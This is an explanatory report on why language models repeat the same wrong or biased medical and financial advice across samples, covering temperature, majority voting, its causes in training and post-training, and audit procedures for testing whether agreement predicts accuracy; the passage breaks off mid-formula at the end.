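# Detecting errors and bias that a language model repeats across samples, in medical and financial advice

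## Background: random errors, systematic errors and repeated sampling

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by repeatedly choosing the next word or piece of a word. This choice usually involves chance, so the model may give different answers to the same question. Many people now ask such models medical and financial questions. A simple way to check the advice is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers match.

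Asking a model the same question several times only exposes errors that vary between answers. If a model gives the wrong drug dose in one answer out of five, a few more attempts will probably produce conflicting doses. But when it gives the same wrong dose every time, asking again won't reveal the error, and the agreement may make the user more confident in it. Repeated sampling also misses consistent bias, such as advice that always favours more tests or riskier investments.

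### How a model draws an answer

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. At each step, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, which typically holds tens or hundreds of thousands. A formula turns the scores into probabilities, and a procedure called the decoder then picks one token and adds it to the text. These steps repeat until the answer is complete. A complete answer produced this way is called a sample.

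The formula has an adjustable setting, the temperature T. If token i has score zᵢ, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy case with four candidate tokens that score 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At T = 1 their probabilities are about 64%, 20%, 14% and 2%. At T = 0.5 the leader's share rises to 87%, and at T = 2 it falls to 45%. At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so software usually treats that setting as an instruction to take the top-scoring token every time, which is greedy decoding.

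Temperature divides every candidate token's score by the same positive number, so it never changes their ranking. If training has left a wrong token with a higher score than the right one, the wrong token will remain more likely at any temperature. *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states that temperature affects how the decoder explores the distribution, not the model's knowledge.

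Once two samples differ by one token, they can drift far apart, because each new token depends on all the text before it. This can happen even when no token is drawn at random. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports sending the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 to Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model since superseded. The result was 80 distinct texts. They differed because server load changes how many requests the hardware processes together, which affects the order in which it adds numbers and therefore how it rounds them. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's place of birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

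Both continuations are true, and all 1,000 texts contained the same date of birth. Differences in wording are therefore a poor guide to differences in substance, and anyone who measures agreement has to compare what the answers mean.

An auditor cannot always choose the temperature. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, requires that requests to GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol omit it. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) list it among the settings that can trigger an error on Claude Haiku 5.5. Auditors can still ask these models the same question many times, but they cannot raise the temperature to make rare answers more likely.

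### What averaging removes

Random error varies from sample to sample. Systematic error stays the same. Suppose the correct dose of a drug is 500 mg, and a model's answers average 600 mg with a standard deviation of 50 mg. The systematic error, b, is 100 mg, and the standard deviation, σ, measures the random part. If someone averages n independent samples, the expected squared error is

b² + σ²/n

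A single answer is typically off by about 112 mg (the square root of 10,000 + 2,500). The average of 25 answers is off by about 100.5 mg, and the average of a million by about 100 mg. Averaging more answers reduces only the random error, which is smaller than the systematic error in this example.

Averaging doesn't work for diagnoses or yes-or-no answers, so the usual substitute is a majority vote, which returns the most common answer among several samples. Voting has the same limit as averaging, because with enough samples it settles on whatever answer the model is most likely to give. If a question has two possible answers and a model picks the right one 60% of the time, a vote over 15 samples is right about 79% of the time. If the model picks the right one only 40% of the time, the vote is right about 21% of the time, which is worse than using a single sample.

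### Self-consistent errors

The extreme case has a name and a formal definition, both from Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*. Take a question and let r be the model's greedy answer, which serves as its most likely one. Draw k further samples r₁, …, rₖ at a temperature above zero. The answer r is a self-consistent error if

r₁ ≡ r₂ ≡ … ≡ rₖ ≡ r, and r is wrong

where ≡ means "has the same meaning as". Tan and colleagues used 15 samples at temperature 0.5. They counted two answers as equivalent if each one logically implied the other, and any wrong answer that failed the test was an inconsistent error.

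The definition depends on k, the number of samples. Suppose a patient asks whether two drugs are safe to take together and the right answer is no. The model answers "no" with probability 0.02 and "yes" otherwise. The chance that 15 samples are all wrong is 0.98^15, or about 74%. With 50 samples it is 36%, and with 100 it is 13%. An auditor would need 149 samples for a 95% chance of seeing the right answer at least once.

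Seeing the right answer once would not help much. In the 26% of cases where at least one of the 15 samples is right, the number of right samples is nearly always one or two, and they look just like random errors. The chance that a majority of the 15 are right is below two in ten billion. Requiring "all samples" is therefore a little strict in practice, and it makes sense to count an error as self-consistent when all or nearly all of the samples share it.

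Would a higher temperature expose the error? Sometimes, but it would not correct it. Suppose the two answers part ways at a single token, and 0.02 is the probability of the right token at T = 1. The temperature formula then gives:

| Temperature | Chance that one sample is right | Chance that all 15 samples are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.04% | 99.4% |
| 1 | 2% | 74% |
| 2 | 12.5% | 13% |

At T = 2, some samples will probably disagree. But the wrong answer still has 87.5% of the probability and fails to win the vote only about once in 6,000 tries. In a real model, the extra randomness would also produce nonsensical tokens.

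Top-p sampling, another common setting, can exclude the right answer altogether. The decoder keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.95, the wrong token, at 98%, is the only one kept, so every sample is wrong no matter how many the auditor draws.

### Majority voting and its premise

Given all this, it may seem odd that anyone trusts a majority vote. The reason is that it often works, and the original results were striking. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced the method, which the research literature calls self-consistency. (The name is unfortunate: it refers to a way of combining answers, and a model whose answers go through it need not be consistent at all.)

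They first showed the model a few worked examples with the reasoning written out, so that it would reason step by step too. They then drew 40 samples per question, mostly at temperatures of 0.5 to 0.7, extracted the final answer from each, and ignored the reasoning. The winner was the answer a with the highest count,

Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a)

where the term is 1 if sample i gave the answer a and 0 otherwise. On GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems, voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4%. That model and the others in the study, including GPT-3, are long since superseded.

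Wang and colleagues hypothesized that the gain arises because correct lines of reasoning, even when they differ, tend to agree on the final answer more than incorrect ones do. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, adds that incorrect reasoning is likely to be diverse and to lead to random errors. Because these errors are spread over many wrong answers, the one right answer should get the most votes.

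The accuracy of a vote depends heavily on how widely the model's errors are scattered. If the model that is right 40% of the time gives the same wrong answer the other 60%, a vote over 15 samples is right about 21% of the time. If its errors are instead spread over twelve different wrong answers at 5% each, the vote is right roughly nine times in ten, even though each sample is still right only 40% of the time.

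This premise is plausible for long calculations, where mistakes can occur at many steps and each leads to a different number. It is much less plausible for a medical question on which one misconception is widespread. It cannot hold for a yes-or-no question, because all wrong answers are the same. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) brings together several later studies that found agreement to be a less reliable sign of correctness than this premise implies.

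Some of the original results suggested that voting has limits. On a task that involved joining the last letters of four words, the smallest model, UL2-20B, scored 0.0% both with and without voting. Voting cannot select a correct answer that never appears in the samples. Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability that the model had assigned to the sample. This did no better than counting the votes equally, because the probabilities were similar. They took this similarity as a sign that the model could not distinguish well between its correct and incorrect solutions.

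Repeated errors also mean that a set of samples contains less information than its size suggests. Across questions, a model's samples on any one question tend to be right or wrong together. *Estimating the Self-Consistency of LLMs* (2025) proposes to describe this with an intraclass correlation, ρ, which is 0 when the samples are unrelated and 1 when the samples on each question are either all right or all wrong. By the standard formula from survey statistics, n samples are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.3, fifteen samples are equivalent to about three, and an unlimited number would be equivalent to 3.3.

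### Wrong answers and biased advice

So far there has been a reference answer to compare with, meaning an answer that the evaluator treats as correct. It may come from an exam key, a rule, a clinical guideline or expert judgement. One reference answer is enough to expose a wrong answer, however often the model repeats it. But reference answers can be out of date or open to dispute, which matters more for advice than for arithmetic.

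Bias is harder to identify because each answer may be acceptable on its own. It is a systematic tilt in recommendations, and it can take two forms. A model may lean in one direction for everyone, for example by suggesting a scan whenever a scan and a few weeks of waiting would be equally reasonable. Or it may treat groups differently when the relevant facts are the same. For example, it might advise a man to put 60% of his savings in shares and a woman with identical finances to put in 50%. A human adviser might approve either figure. Fifteen samples for each client could repeat that client's figure every time, so the ten-point gap would be visible only to someone who compared his answers with hers.

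Establishing a tilt also takes many cases. If two funds are equally suitable and a model recommends the first in 14 cases out of 20, an unbiased chooser would produce a split at least that uneven about 12% of the time. A split of 140 out of 200 would be very unlikely to arise by chance. The 200 have to be different cases, because drawing ten samples on each of the original 20 would mostly measure the same 20 leanings more precisely. *Estimating the Self-Consistency of LLMs* reports a related result for estimates of how often a model departs from its own most common answer. Part of the error in such an estimate shrinks only as the number of questions grows, however many times the auditor repeats each one.

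### Scoring a warning signal

Agreement is one of several signals that might separate correct answers from wrong ones. The usual measure of how well such a signal does this is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. If every wrong answer in a test has 100% agreement, no correct answer can score higher, so the AUROC of agreement cannot exceed 0.5.

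### The order of checks

It makes sense for an auditor to start with the checks that take the least effort and to save experts' time for questions that can't be resolved with the other checks.

1. Put each question to the model several times and record the agreement, meaning the share of samples that give the most common answer. Low agreement is a warning in itself.
2. Where reference answers exist, compare them with the answers on which the samples agree. This gives the high-agreement error rate, which is the share of wrong answers among those whose agreement passes a chosen threshold.
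3. Reword the questions, in case an answer depends on one particular phrasing.
4. Compare the model's stated confidence with its actual accuracy on questions whose answers are known, and look at which errors still come with high confidence.
5. Run paired tests: put the same case to the model twice with one detail changed, such as the client's sex, and see whether the advice changes.
6. Check the answers against other models and, above all, against outside sources such as guidelines, official rules and published rates.
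7. Give experts a random selection of answers to review, including ones on which every sample agreed, and repeat the exercise whenever the provider changes the model.

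## Identifying why a model repeats a wrong answer

Tan and colleagues, who defined self-consistent errors, did not establish what causes them. They suspected misconceptions in the training data and biases from later training, and suggested controlled experiments. Researchers have now run such experiments for some causes by planting false rules and misleading associations in training text, rewarding models for agreeing with their own majority answer, and switching reasoning on and off. The link from outdated medical guidance and prompt wording to repeated errors is still mostly an inference. The evidence on post-training is stronger than that but incomplete. Post-training clearly makes answers more alike, but most studies of it don't look at wrong answers separately.

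### Misconceptions and outdated guidance

A language model first learns by predicting the next token in a large body of text, and that task does not reward truth as such. If most pages about a remedy repeat the same myth, the myth is the best prediction. Researchers call the resulting error an imitative falsehood.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested the mechanism by training small models from scratch on mathematical problems. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In some training sets the errors were random. In others, a single false rule produced every error of a given type. The measure was

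share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σᵢ P(falseᵢ))

where the sum covers every wrong solution that the error generator could have produced. A model that merely copied the frequencies in its training text would score 50%. With 86 million parameters, a model scored 59.0% against random errors but only 48.8% against a consistent false rule, and most of that small shortfall came from differences in the length of the solutions. So the model partly filtered out scattered mistakes, but it had no preference for the truth over a coherent mistake.

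This result has limits. Smaller models didn't filter out even random errors, and models did favor the truth over one false rule of a different design. Arithmetic rules are also very different from medical beliefs. Krestnikov connects the finding to TruthfulQA, a 2022 test on which models reproduced falsehoods common among humans. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) adds that later training reduces some of these errors, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. A famous myth may therefore be a poor test of a current model.

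A model can repeat outdated guidance because old text has had longer to spread. *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) collected 512 medical questions on which a Cochrane review, a systematic summary of the evidence, had changed its verdict. In 2011, for example, reviewers found too little evidence to say whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeat urinary infections in children, but by 2019 they concluded that the drugs may help. Six of the eight models tested scored better against the outdated verdicts than against the current ones. All eight models have since been superseded.

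The gaps were small, though. GPT-4o's F1 score, which penalises both wrong and missed labels, was 34.1 out of 100 against the old verdicts and 31.1 against the new ones. Caution could explain part of this gap, because "Not enough information" was the old verdict on 237 questions and the new one on only 160. A model that often gave that answer would match more of the old verdicts and so look out of date.

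Vladika and colleagues also found that the public training set of one of the models, OLMo 2, mentions older reviews more often than newer ones. That fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since nobody changed how often the reviews appear and retrained the model. Each model answered each question only once, at temperature 0, so the study didn't measure whether the outdated answers would recur across samples.

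Putting the new guideline in the prompt does not reliably correct a model's answer. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models an old recommendation together with evidence from the updated guideline, for 1,709 revisions. The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol (since superseded), recognised 98.0% of the revisions but fully incorporated only 77.9%. Most failures did not involve outdated advice. With Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, 41.5% of responses fell short of full incorporation, but only 5.9% retained outdated content. Many of the other failures left out a condition or misstated the strength of the recommendation. Instructing the model to prioritise the revised evidence reduced the share of responses with outdated content to 4.3% but did not significantly improve full incorporation.

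When a model repeats a wrong answer because its knowledge is outdated, the answer was correct under earlier guidance. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this problem in cancer care, where models give incorrect staging, recommend superseded treatments, and confidently justify their answers with evidence that was valid under earlier standards. An auditor can look for an earlier guideline edition that matches the wrong answer, and check whether errors cluster on topics where the guidance has changed.

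### The pull of common answers

A model can also learn to repeat a wrong answer from text that contains no errors. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) showed this in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, using invented profiles of 20,000 people, each with six attributes such as birth city and employer. A person's surname determined an attribute with probability ρ, and otherwise the attribute was random. They trained small models on part of this data and varied only ρ. As ρ rose, the models made more confident errors that followed the surname pattern, and error-detection methods worked less well. Models with up to a billion parameters showed the same problem. Training models to say "I don't know" about unfamiliar people also worked less well when ρ was high.

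An example shows why samples would agree on such errors. Suppose 90% of the people with a certain surname were born in one city. If a model knows nothing else about a person and its probabilities match the data, it will name that city in about 90% of its samples. For the 10% born elsewhere, a majority vote over 15 samples is almost certain to be wrong. The same problem arises when a rare disease shares its symptoms with a common one.

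The same researchers looked for this effect in GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and two smaller models, all since superseded. They asked each model a set of short factual questions, repeating each question ten times. They estimated how strongly a question and its majority answer were associated by dividing the number of Wikipedia articles that mention the people or things in both by the number that mention those in either. The ten answers agreed more when this ratio was higher. But the researchers didn't control the ratio as they had controlled ρ, and questions whose names often appear together may also be easier, which could itself raise agreement.

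Errors from this cause should occur mainly in atypical cases, because the model gives them the answer that is right for typical cases. Auditors can test for this cause by including cases in which one detail rules out the usual answer.

### Post-training that narrows the answers

After the initial training on text, developers make a model more useful through further stages of training, known as post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers. In preference training, it learns to favour answers that people or other models preferred. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for good results.

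These stages may concentrate probability on one answer for two reasons. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) describes earlier research showing that people who rate answers tend to prefer those to which the model already gave high probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct. Training on such ratings favours conventional answers. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies the goal of reinforcement learning itself as a cause. A model can maximise its average reward by always giving one high-scoring answer, so varying its answers does not increase the reward.

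Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the process through 13 published versions of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They drew 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the outputs differed in meaning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the original model's diversity.

| Version | Fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
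|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93% |

Think learned from reasoning written by two other models, while Instruct learned from a wider range of sources. The training data therefore seems to matter as well as the method, although this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data, because Instruct started from the fine-tuned version of Think. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that fine-tuning can also leave a model's output too diverse rather than too narrow, depending on the model and the data.

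Some of the drop in diversity occurs because the model gives fewer wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct outputs, 83% of the drop remained on a test of following instructions, but only 38% on a programming test. Because these figures cover only correct answers, they don't show whether the remaining wrong answers had become more alike.

Model size may add to the effect. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) found that larger models gave less varied answers than smaller ones, but only after post-training, and that more post-training examples reduced variety further. This might help explain why, in Tan and colleagues' data, larger models in the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families (both since superseded) made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more.

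An auditor who reads the samples may miss this narrowing. In Olmo 3, the range of vocabulary held steady or grew while the meanings converged. On school-level maths problems, 16 outputs had only as much variety as about 1.3 distinct ones. The sign of narrowing is a set of answers that are worded differently but recommend the same thing.

### Rewards for agreeing with the majority

Some training methods, such as test-time reinforcement learning, treat a model's most common answer to a question as correct. The model answers the question many times without access to the correct answer, and training rewards every sample that gives the most common answer.

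Training that reinforces a model's majority answer can turn uncertainty into a self-consistent error. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 55% of the time and the right one 45% of the time, and each round of training doubles the odds of the majority answer. After five rounds, the model gives the wrong answer 97.5% of the time. Repeated sampling would easily have exposed the original uncertainty, but the chance that 15 samples are all wrong has risen from about 1 in 8,000 to 68%.

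Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two sources of error in such an answer key. For a question with two possible answers, the chance that the key is wrong is

U = B + (1 − 2B)V

Here B is 1 if the model's most likely answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, and V is the chance that the majority answer among the samples differs from the most likely answer. Drawing more samples brings V towards zero, so U approaches B.

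In their experiments, majority-vote training improved Qwen2.5-7B on all six benchmarks, raising its score on a set of competition maths problems from 43.1% to 52.7%. The smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B also improved on the competition problems, but its score on the maths questions of a multiple-choice test fell from 39.5% to 10.9%. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) attributes this difference to the way training on self-generated rewards amplifies whatever the model already prefers, which helps when the model's confidence matches its accuracy. Training eventually collapsed with every such method the study tested, whatever the settings.

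When only a few samples agree on the majority answer, each of them can have a large influence on training. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) gives the weight that a common training algorithm attaches to each rewarded sample as √((1 − f)/f), where f is the share of samples that match the majority answer. The weight is 0.33 when 90% match, but 3, or nine times as much, when answers are so widely scattered that only 10% match. The majority answer is also least reliable in these scattered cases, since *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that false majorities become much more common as questions get harder.

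Most of the rewards can be correct even when the answer key is wrong, which *TRUER* (2026) calls a "lucky hit". Suppose three of ten samples share a wrong answer, one is right, and the other six each give a different wrong answer. The three win the vote, so training rewards their wrong answer and gives the right one nothing. The other six correctly receive nothing, so 60% of the rewards are still right.

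These experiments establish the effect in small open models, mostly on maths and science questions. They don't show whether any company has trained a medical or financial assistant this way. If one has, agreement between samples would rise from one version to the next while accuracy on a fixed set of questions stayed flat or fell. An auditor needs to keep samples from each version to detect this.

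### Reasoning that makes errors more alike

Writing out their reasoning before they answer usually makes models more accurate, but it can also make their remaining errors more alike. Althoubi isolated this effect by running Qwen3 with and without reasoning on the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training), so differences in training data, size or post-training cannot explain the result.

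Althoubi ran the Qwen3 versions with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters in both modes, and added two Olmo 3 models that reason and two Gemma 3 models that don't. (Qwen3 and Gemma 3 have since been superseded.) That makes eight models, counting each Qwen3 mode separately. Each answered 1,171 problems eight times, which gave 74,944 samples, half of them from Qwen3. Three of the five benchmarks (MATH-500, AIME and AMC) are sets of open-answer maths problems. The other two are multiple-choice tests, GPQA-Diamond on graduate-level science and MMLU-Pro on many subjects.

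The main measure is the collision index, the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem coincide. If n samples on problem p are wrong, and nₐ of them give the particular wrong answer a, the index is

C(p) = Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Suppose a model answers a dosing question eight times and gets six wrong. Four of the six wrong answers say 250 mg, one says 750 mg and one says 1,000 mg. The index is (4 × 3 + 0 + 0) / (6 × 5), or 0.4. It would be 1 if all six gave the same dose and 0 if all six differed.

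Switching reasoning on raised the average index in all ten comparisons, with a median increase of 0.133:

| Benchmark | 8B, off | 8B, on | 32B, off | 32B, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.379 | 0.509 | 0.297 | 0.487 |
| AIME | 0.141 | 0.263 | 0.096 | 0.193 |
| AMC | 0.218 | 0.253 | 0.163 | 0.594 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.650 | 0.771 | 0.609 | 0.744 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.601 | 0.748 | 0.590 | 0.771 |

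If reasoning made no difference, ten increases out of ten would happen about once in a thousand times. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the comparisons involve only two sets of weights and aren't fully independent. Individually, four of the ten are compatible with no change. A model also gets fewer problems wrong when it reasons, so its errors come from a harder set, which could bias the comparison. Althoubi therefore repeated the analysis on problems where the model made at least two errors with reasoning and at least two without. Nine comparisons had enough data, and the index rose in all nine, with a median increase of 0.124.

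Overall, majority voting was almost as useful with reasoning as without it. Reasoning made errors more concentrated, which should make voting less useful, but it also reduced the number of problems where the spread of errors could matter. Althoubi found that the share of problems where fewer than half of the samples were right fell from 36.9% to 13.6%. On MATH-500, a vote over eight samples closed about a quarter of the gap between single-sample accuracy and 100%, both for the four models that reasoned and for the four that didn't. On problems where only a minority of samples were right, the vote found the right answer 9.8% of the time with reasoning and 14.4% without, but there were too few such problems to tell whether the difference was real.

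Althoubi tested seven methods of giving more weight to confident samples, on eight models and five benchmarks. None of the 280 combinations beat plain majority voting after correction for the number of tests. The weighted vote chose the same answer as the plain vote 98.5% of the time, and when they differed, the weighted vote was right in only 56.3% of cases. In Qwen3-8B, a high probability for the final answer was associated with errors when reasoning was on and with correct answers when it was off. One explanation is that the reasoning has already determined the answer, so the probability mainly reflects how strongly the reasoning points to that answer.

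Karouzos and colleagues found that Olmo 3 Think's answers remained just as similar in meaning when they suppressed its reasoning. This may not contradict the earlier finding, because they compared all the answers together, right and wrong. On maths problems, they also tested whether one answer logically implied another. By that measure, the answers varied more without reasoning, which they attributed to more varied wrong answers. Post-training may narrow a model's answers in general, and reasoning may make the remaining errors more alike.

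Althoubi's design provides the strongest evidence for any of these causes, though extending it to medical or financial advice is an inference. If the provider allows it, an auditor can ask the model the same question with reasoning on and with it off. If reasoning is causing the model to repeat the same wrong answers, its wrong answers will vary more with reasoning off.

### How much a fixed preference explains

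The simplest explanation for repeated errors is that a model has a fixed preference for one wrong answer to a question, and each sample independently reflects that preference. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much of the agreement on wrong answers this explains.

They worked with batches of 32 or 50 samples on the same question and took those in which the most common answer was wrong. For each one, they estimated the model's accuracy and its preferences among wrong answers from other batches on that question. They then simulated independent samples with those preferences and kept the simulated batches that also had a wrong majority. The result is a ratio:

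φ = agreement in the simulated batches / agreement in the real batches

If wrong batches show 80% agreement on average and the simulated ones show 72%, φ is 0.9, and a fixed preference accounts for nine-tenths of the agreement. (The full method first divides both figures by (1 − p)/(C − 1), where p is the model's accuracy and C is the number of possible answers. This is the share that each wrong answer would receive if errors were spread evenly, and it cancels out of φ.)

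For five recent open-weight models from the Qwen and Gemma families, φ was between 1.00 and 1.06 on both GPQA-Diamond and AIME, so a fixed preference was enough to explain all the agreement. The slight excess over 1 came from estimating the preferences from only three other batches. For the GPT-4.1 family, which has since been superseded, φ was 0.81 to 0.93 on GPQA-Diamond and 0.59 to 0.78 on AIME, so some of the agreement had another source.

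The data cannot show whether the apparent difference in how the two groups of models fail comes from the models or from how the researchers collected the samples. The open-weight models all answered under one protocol, at temperature 0.7. The GPT-4.1 samples all came from an earlier audit by Ding, in which 53 people each wrote their own prompts and the temperature was not recorded.

Differences between prompts alone could produce a low φ. Suppose half of the prompts lead a model to wrong answer A in 90% of samples and to wrong answer B in the rest, while the other half do the reverse. Every batch then shows about 90% agreement. But the two answers are equally common when pooled over many people, so simulated batches of 50 would show only about 56% agreement. That gives a φ of about 0.62, within the range for GPT-4.1 on AIME. When Zhang and colleagues allowed preferences to vary between batches,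 the simulated agreement on AIME was even higher than the real agreement. Such variation could therefore explain the gap, but the simulation doesn't prove that it did. Running GPT-4.1 under the fixed protocol would help to settle this.

The open-weight result is closer to what happens when someone asks a model the same question repeatedly. But we can't tell from φ whether the fixed preference came from old guidelines, a common association or post-training.

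### Framing that every sample inherits

Every sample begins from the same prompt. If a patient writes "my heartburn is back" when the real problem is a heart condition, each answer starts from the wrong diagnosis. A first impression in a triage note or the order of options in a multiple-choice question can have the same effect.

The evidence that wording changes answers is fairly good. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that both people and models sometimes responded differently to the same everyday problem when it was framed differently. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), 38 models answered graduate economics problems in their original and altered forms. They were right on 58.7% of the originals and 52.5% of all versions combined. But a drop in average accuracy doesn't show that a model repeats the same wrong answer in every sample. Like the variation among the GPT-4.1 prompts,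 it makes framing a plausible cause of self-consistent errors but doesn't separate framing from other possible causes.

When a prompt's wording causes a repeated error, the model's answers mostly agree within each wording, but the most common answer changes from one wording to the next. A misconception from the training text is more likely to persist across wordings, so an error that disappears when the auditor rephrases the question is probably caused at least partly by the prompt.

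## Testing whether agreement across samples predicts accuracy

If all 15 samples recommend the same dose, the chance that the dose is wrong could be 1% or 50%, depending on the model and the kind of question. An auditor can't infer that chance from the causes of repeated errors, and has to draw samples on questions with known answers and count how often the answer the samples agree on is wrong.

### The procedure

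The test needs questions with reference answers, ideally several hundred, that resemble those users will ask. For each question, the auditor draws K samples, records their agreement, and marks the most common answer right or wrong.

The auditor then chooses a threshold and accepts only answers whose agreement reaches it. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives simple formulas for the result. If C accepted answers are correct, E are wrong, and the test has N questions,

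coverage = (C + E) / N

error rate = E / (C + E)

Suppose a test has 200 medical questions, with ten samples on each:

| Agreement required | Accepted | Wrong | Coverage | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 120 | 12 | 60% | 10% |
| At least 80% | 160 | 24 | 80% | 15% |
| None | 200 | 44 | 100% | 22% |

Plotting the error rate against coverage for every threshold gives a risk–coverage curve. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) calls the area under this curve a popular summary, with a smaller area meaning fewer errors. The curve starts low and rises as the auditor accepts less certain answers if agreement predicts accuracy well, and it is flat if agreement is useless. Even the strictest threshold, 100% agreement, accepts errors that the model repeats in every sample, so no threshold in this example can bring the error rate below 10%.

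The auditor should also check the reference answers. If the model gives the right answer every time but the answer key is wrong, the result looks exactly like a self-consistent error. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) gave two models 100 trivia questions and reviewed every apparent error by hand. The review reduced the number of errors from 12 to 8 for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 14 to 9 for DeepSeek Flash. Some answers were right but in an unexpected form, and one answer key wrongly listed the tennis player Jimmy Connors as having ten Grand Slam titles instead of eight.

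### Choosing the number of samples, the temperature and the threshold

When K, the number of samples, is very small, a model looks more consistent than it is. If a model gives its most common answer 80% of the time, three samples will all give that answer about half the time, but ten samples will do so only 11% of the time.

Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026), in *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, counted a model as consistent on a question if it gave the same answer in at least nine of ten repetitions. They chose this rule to match a model that gives the same answer 99% of the time. Such a model almost always passes, but a model that gives its most common answer only 80% of the time still passes in 38% of cases.

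Ten to twenty samples per question are probably enough for most audits. Beyond that, adding questions is better than adding samples. In the example above, 12 errors among 120 unanimous answers are compatible with a true error rate of about 6% to 17%, and drawing 100 samples per question would barely narrow that range.

The temperature should normally be the one that users get. A higher temperature makes unanimous answers rarer, and sometimes more reliable. When Pinhanez and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B on general-knowledge questions at temperature 0.3, it was sure of 53% of its answers, and 81% of those were right. At temperature 1.0 it was sure of only 11%, but 94% of those were right. On medical exam questions this often failed. BioMistral-7B, a model trained on medical text, went from being sure of 75% of its answers to 35%, while accuracy on those answers fell from 34% to 20%. (Both models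 have since been superseded.)

The right threshold depends on the cost of errors. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* scores a correct answer as 1 − τ, a wrong one as −τ, and a withheld one as zero. The average score per question is

coverage × (1 − error rate − τ)

If a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right answer does good, τ is 0.8. With this τ, accepting only unanimous answers in the example scores 0.06, accepting answers with at least 80% agreement scores 0.04, and accepting all answers scores −0.02. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm, τ is 0.9, and even accepting only unanimous answers scores zero.

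An auditor who tries several thresholds and keeps the best one will tend to underestimate its error rate. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, guard against this with a statistical test. For a maximum acceptable error rate α, they calculate the chance of seeing so few errors if the true rate were exactly α:

p = P(Binomial(n, α) ≤ E)

Here n is the number of accepted answers. They use a threshold only if p is small, and they require a smaller p when they try more thresholds. For 12 errors in 120 answers, p is about 0.3% if α is 20% and about 8% if α is 15%, so the auditor could be confident that the error rate is below 20% but not that it is below 15%, even though the observed rate was 10%. This holds only if future questions come from the same mix as the test questions.

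### The mathematics of majority voting

Suppose a question has two possible answers and each sample is right with probability q, independently of the others. With an odd number of samples n, the chance that the majority is right is

P = Σⱼ (n choose j) qʲ(1 − q)ⁿ⁻ʲ

where the sum runs over every j greater than n/2. The table gives the results for two single questions, and for a test of 100 questions in which q is 0.95 for 80 of them and 0.05 for the other 20.

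| Samples | q = 0.6 | q = 0.4 | Test of 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 40.0% | 77.0% |
| 3 | 64.8% | 35.2% | 79.6% |
| 5 | 68.3% | 31.7% | 79.9% |
| 15 | 78.7% | 21.3% | 80.0% |

With q = 0.6, accuracy reaches 95% at about 65 samples, but with q = 0.4, it falls to about 5% at the same number of samples.

Liu (2026), in *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*, gives an exact formula for the effect of two more samples. If there are already 2m + 1, accuracy changes by

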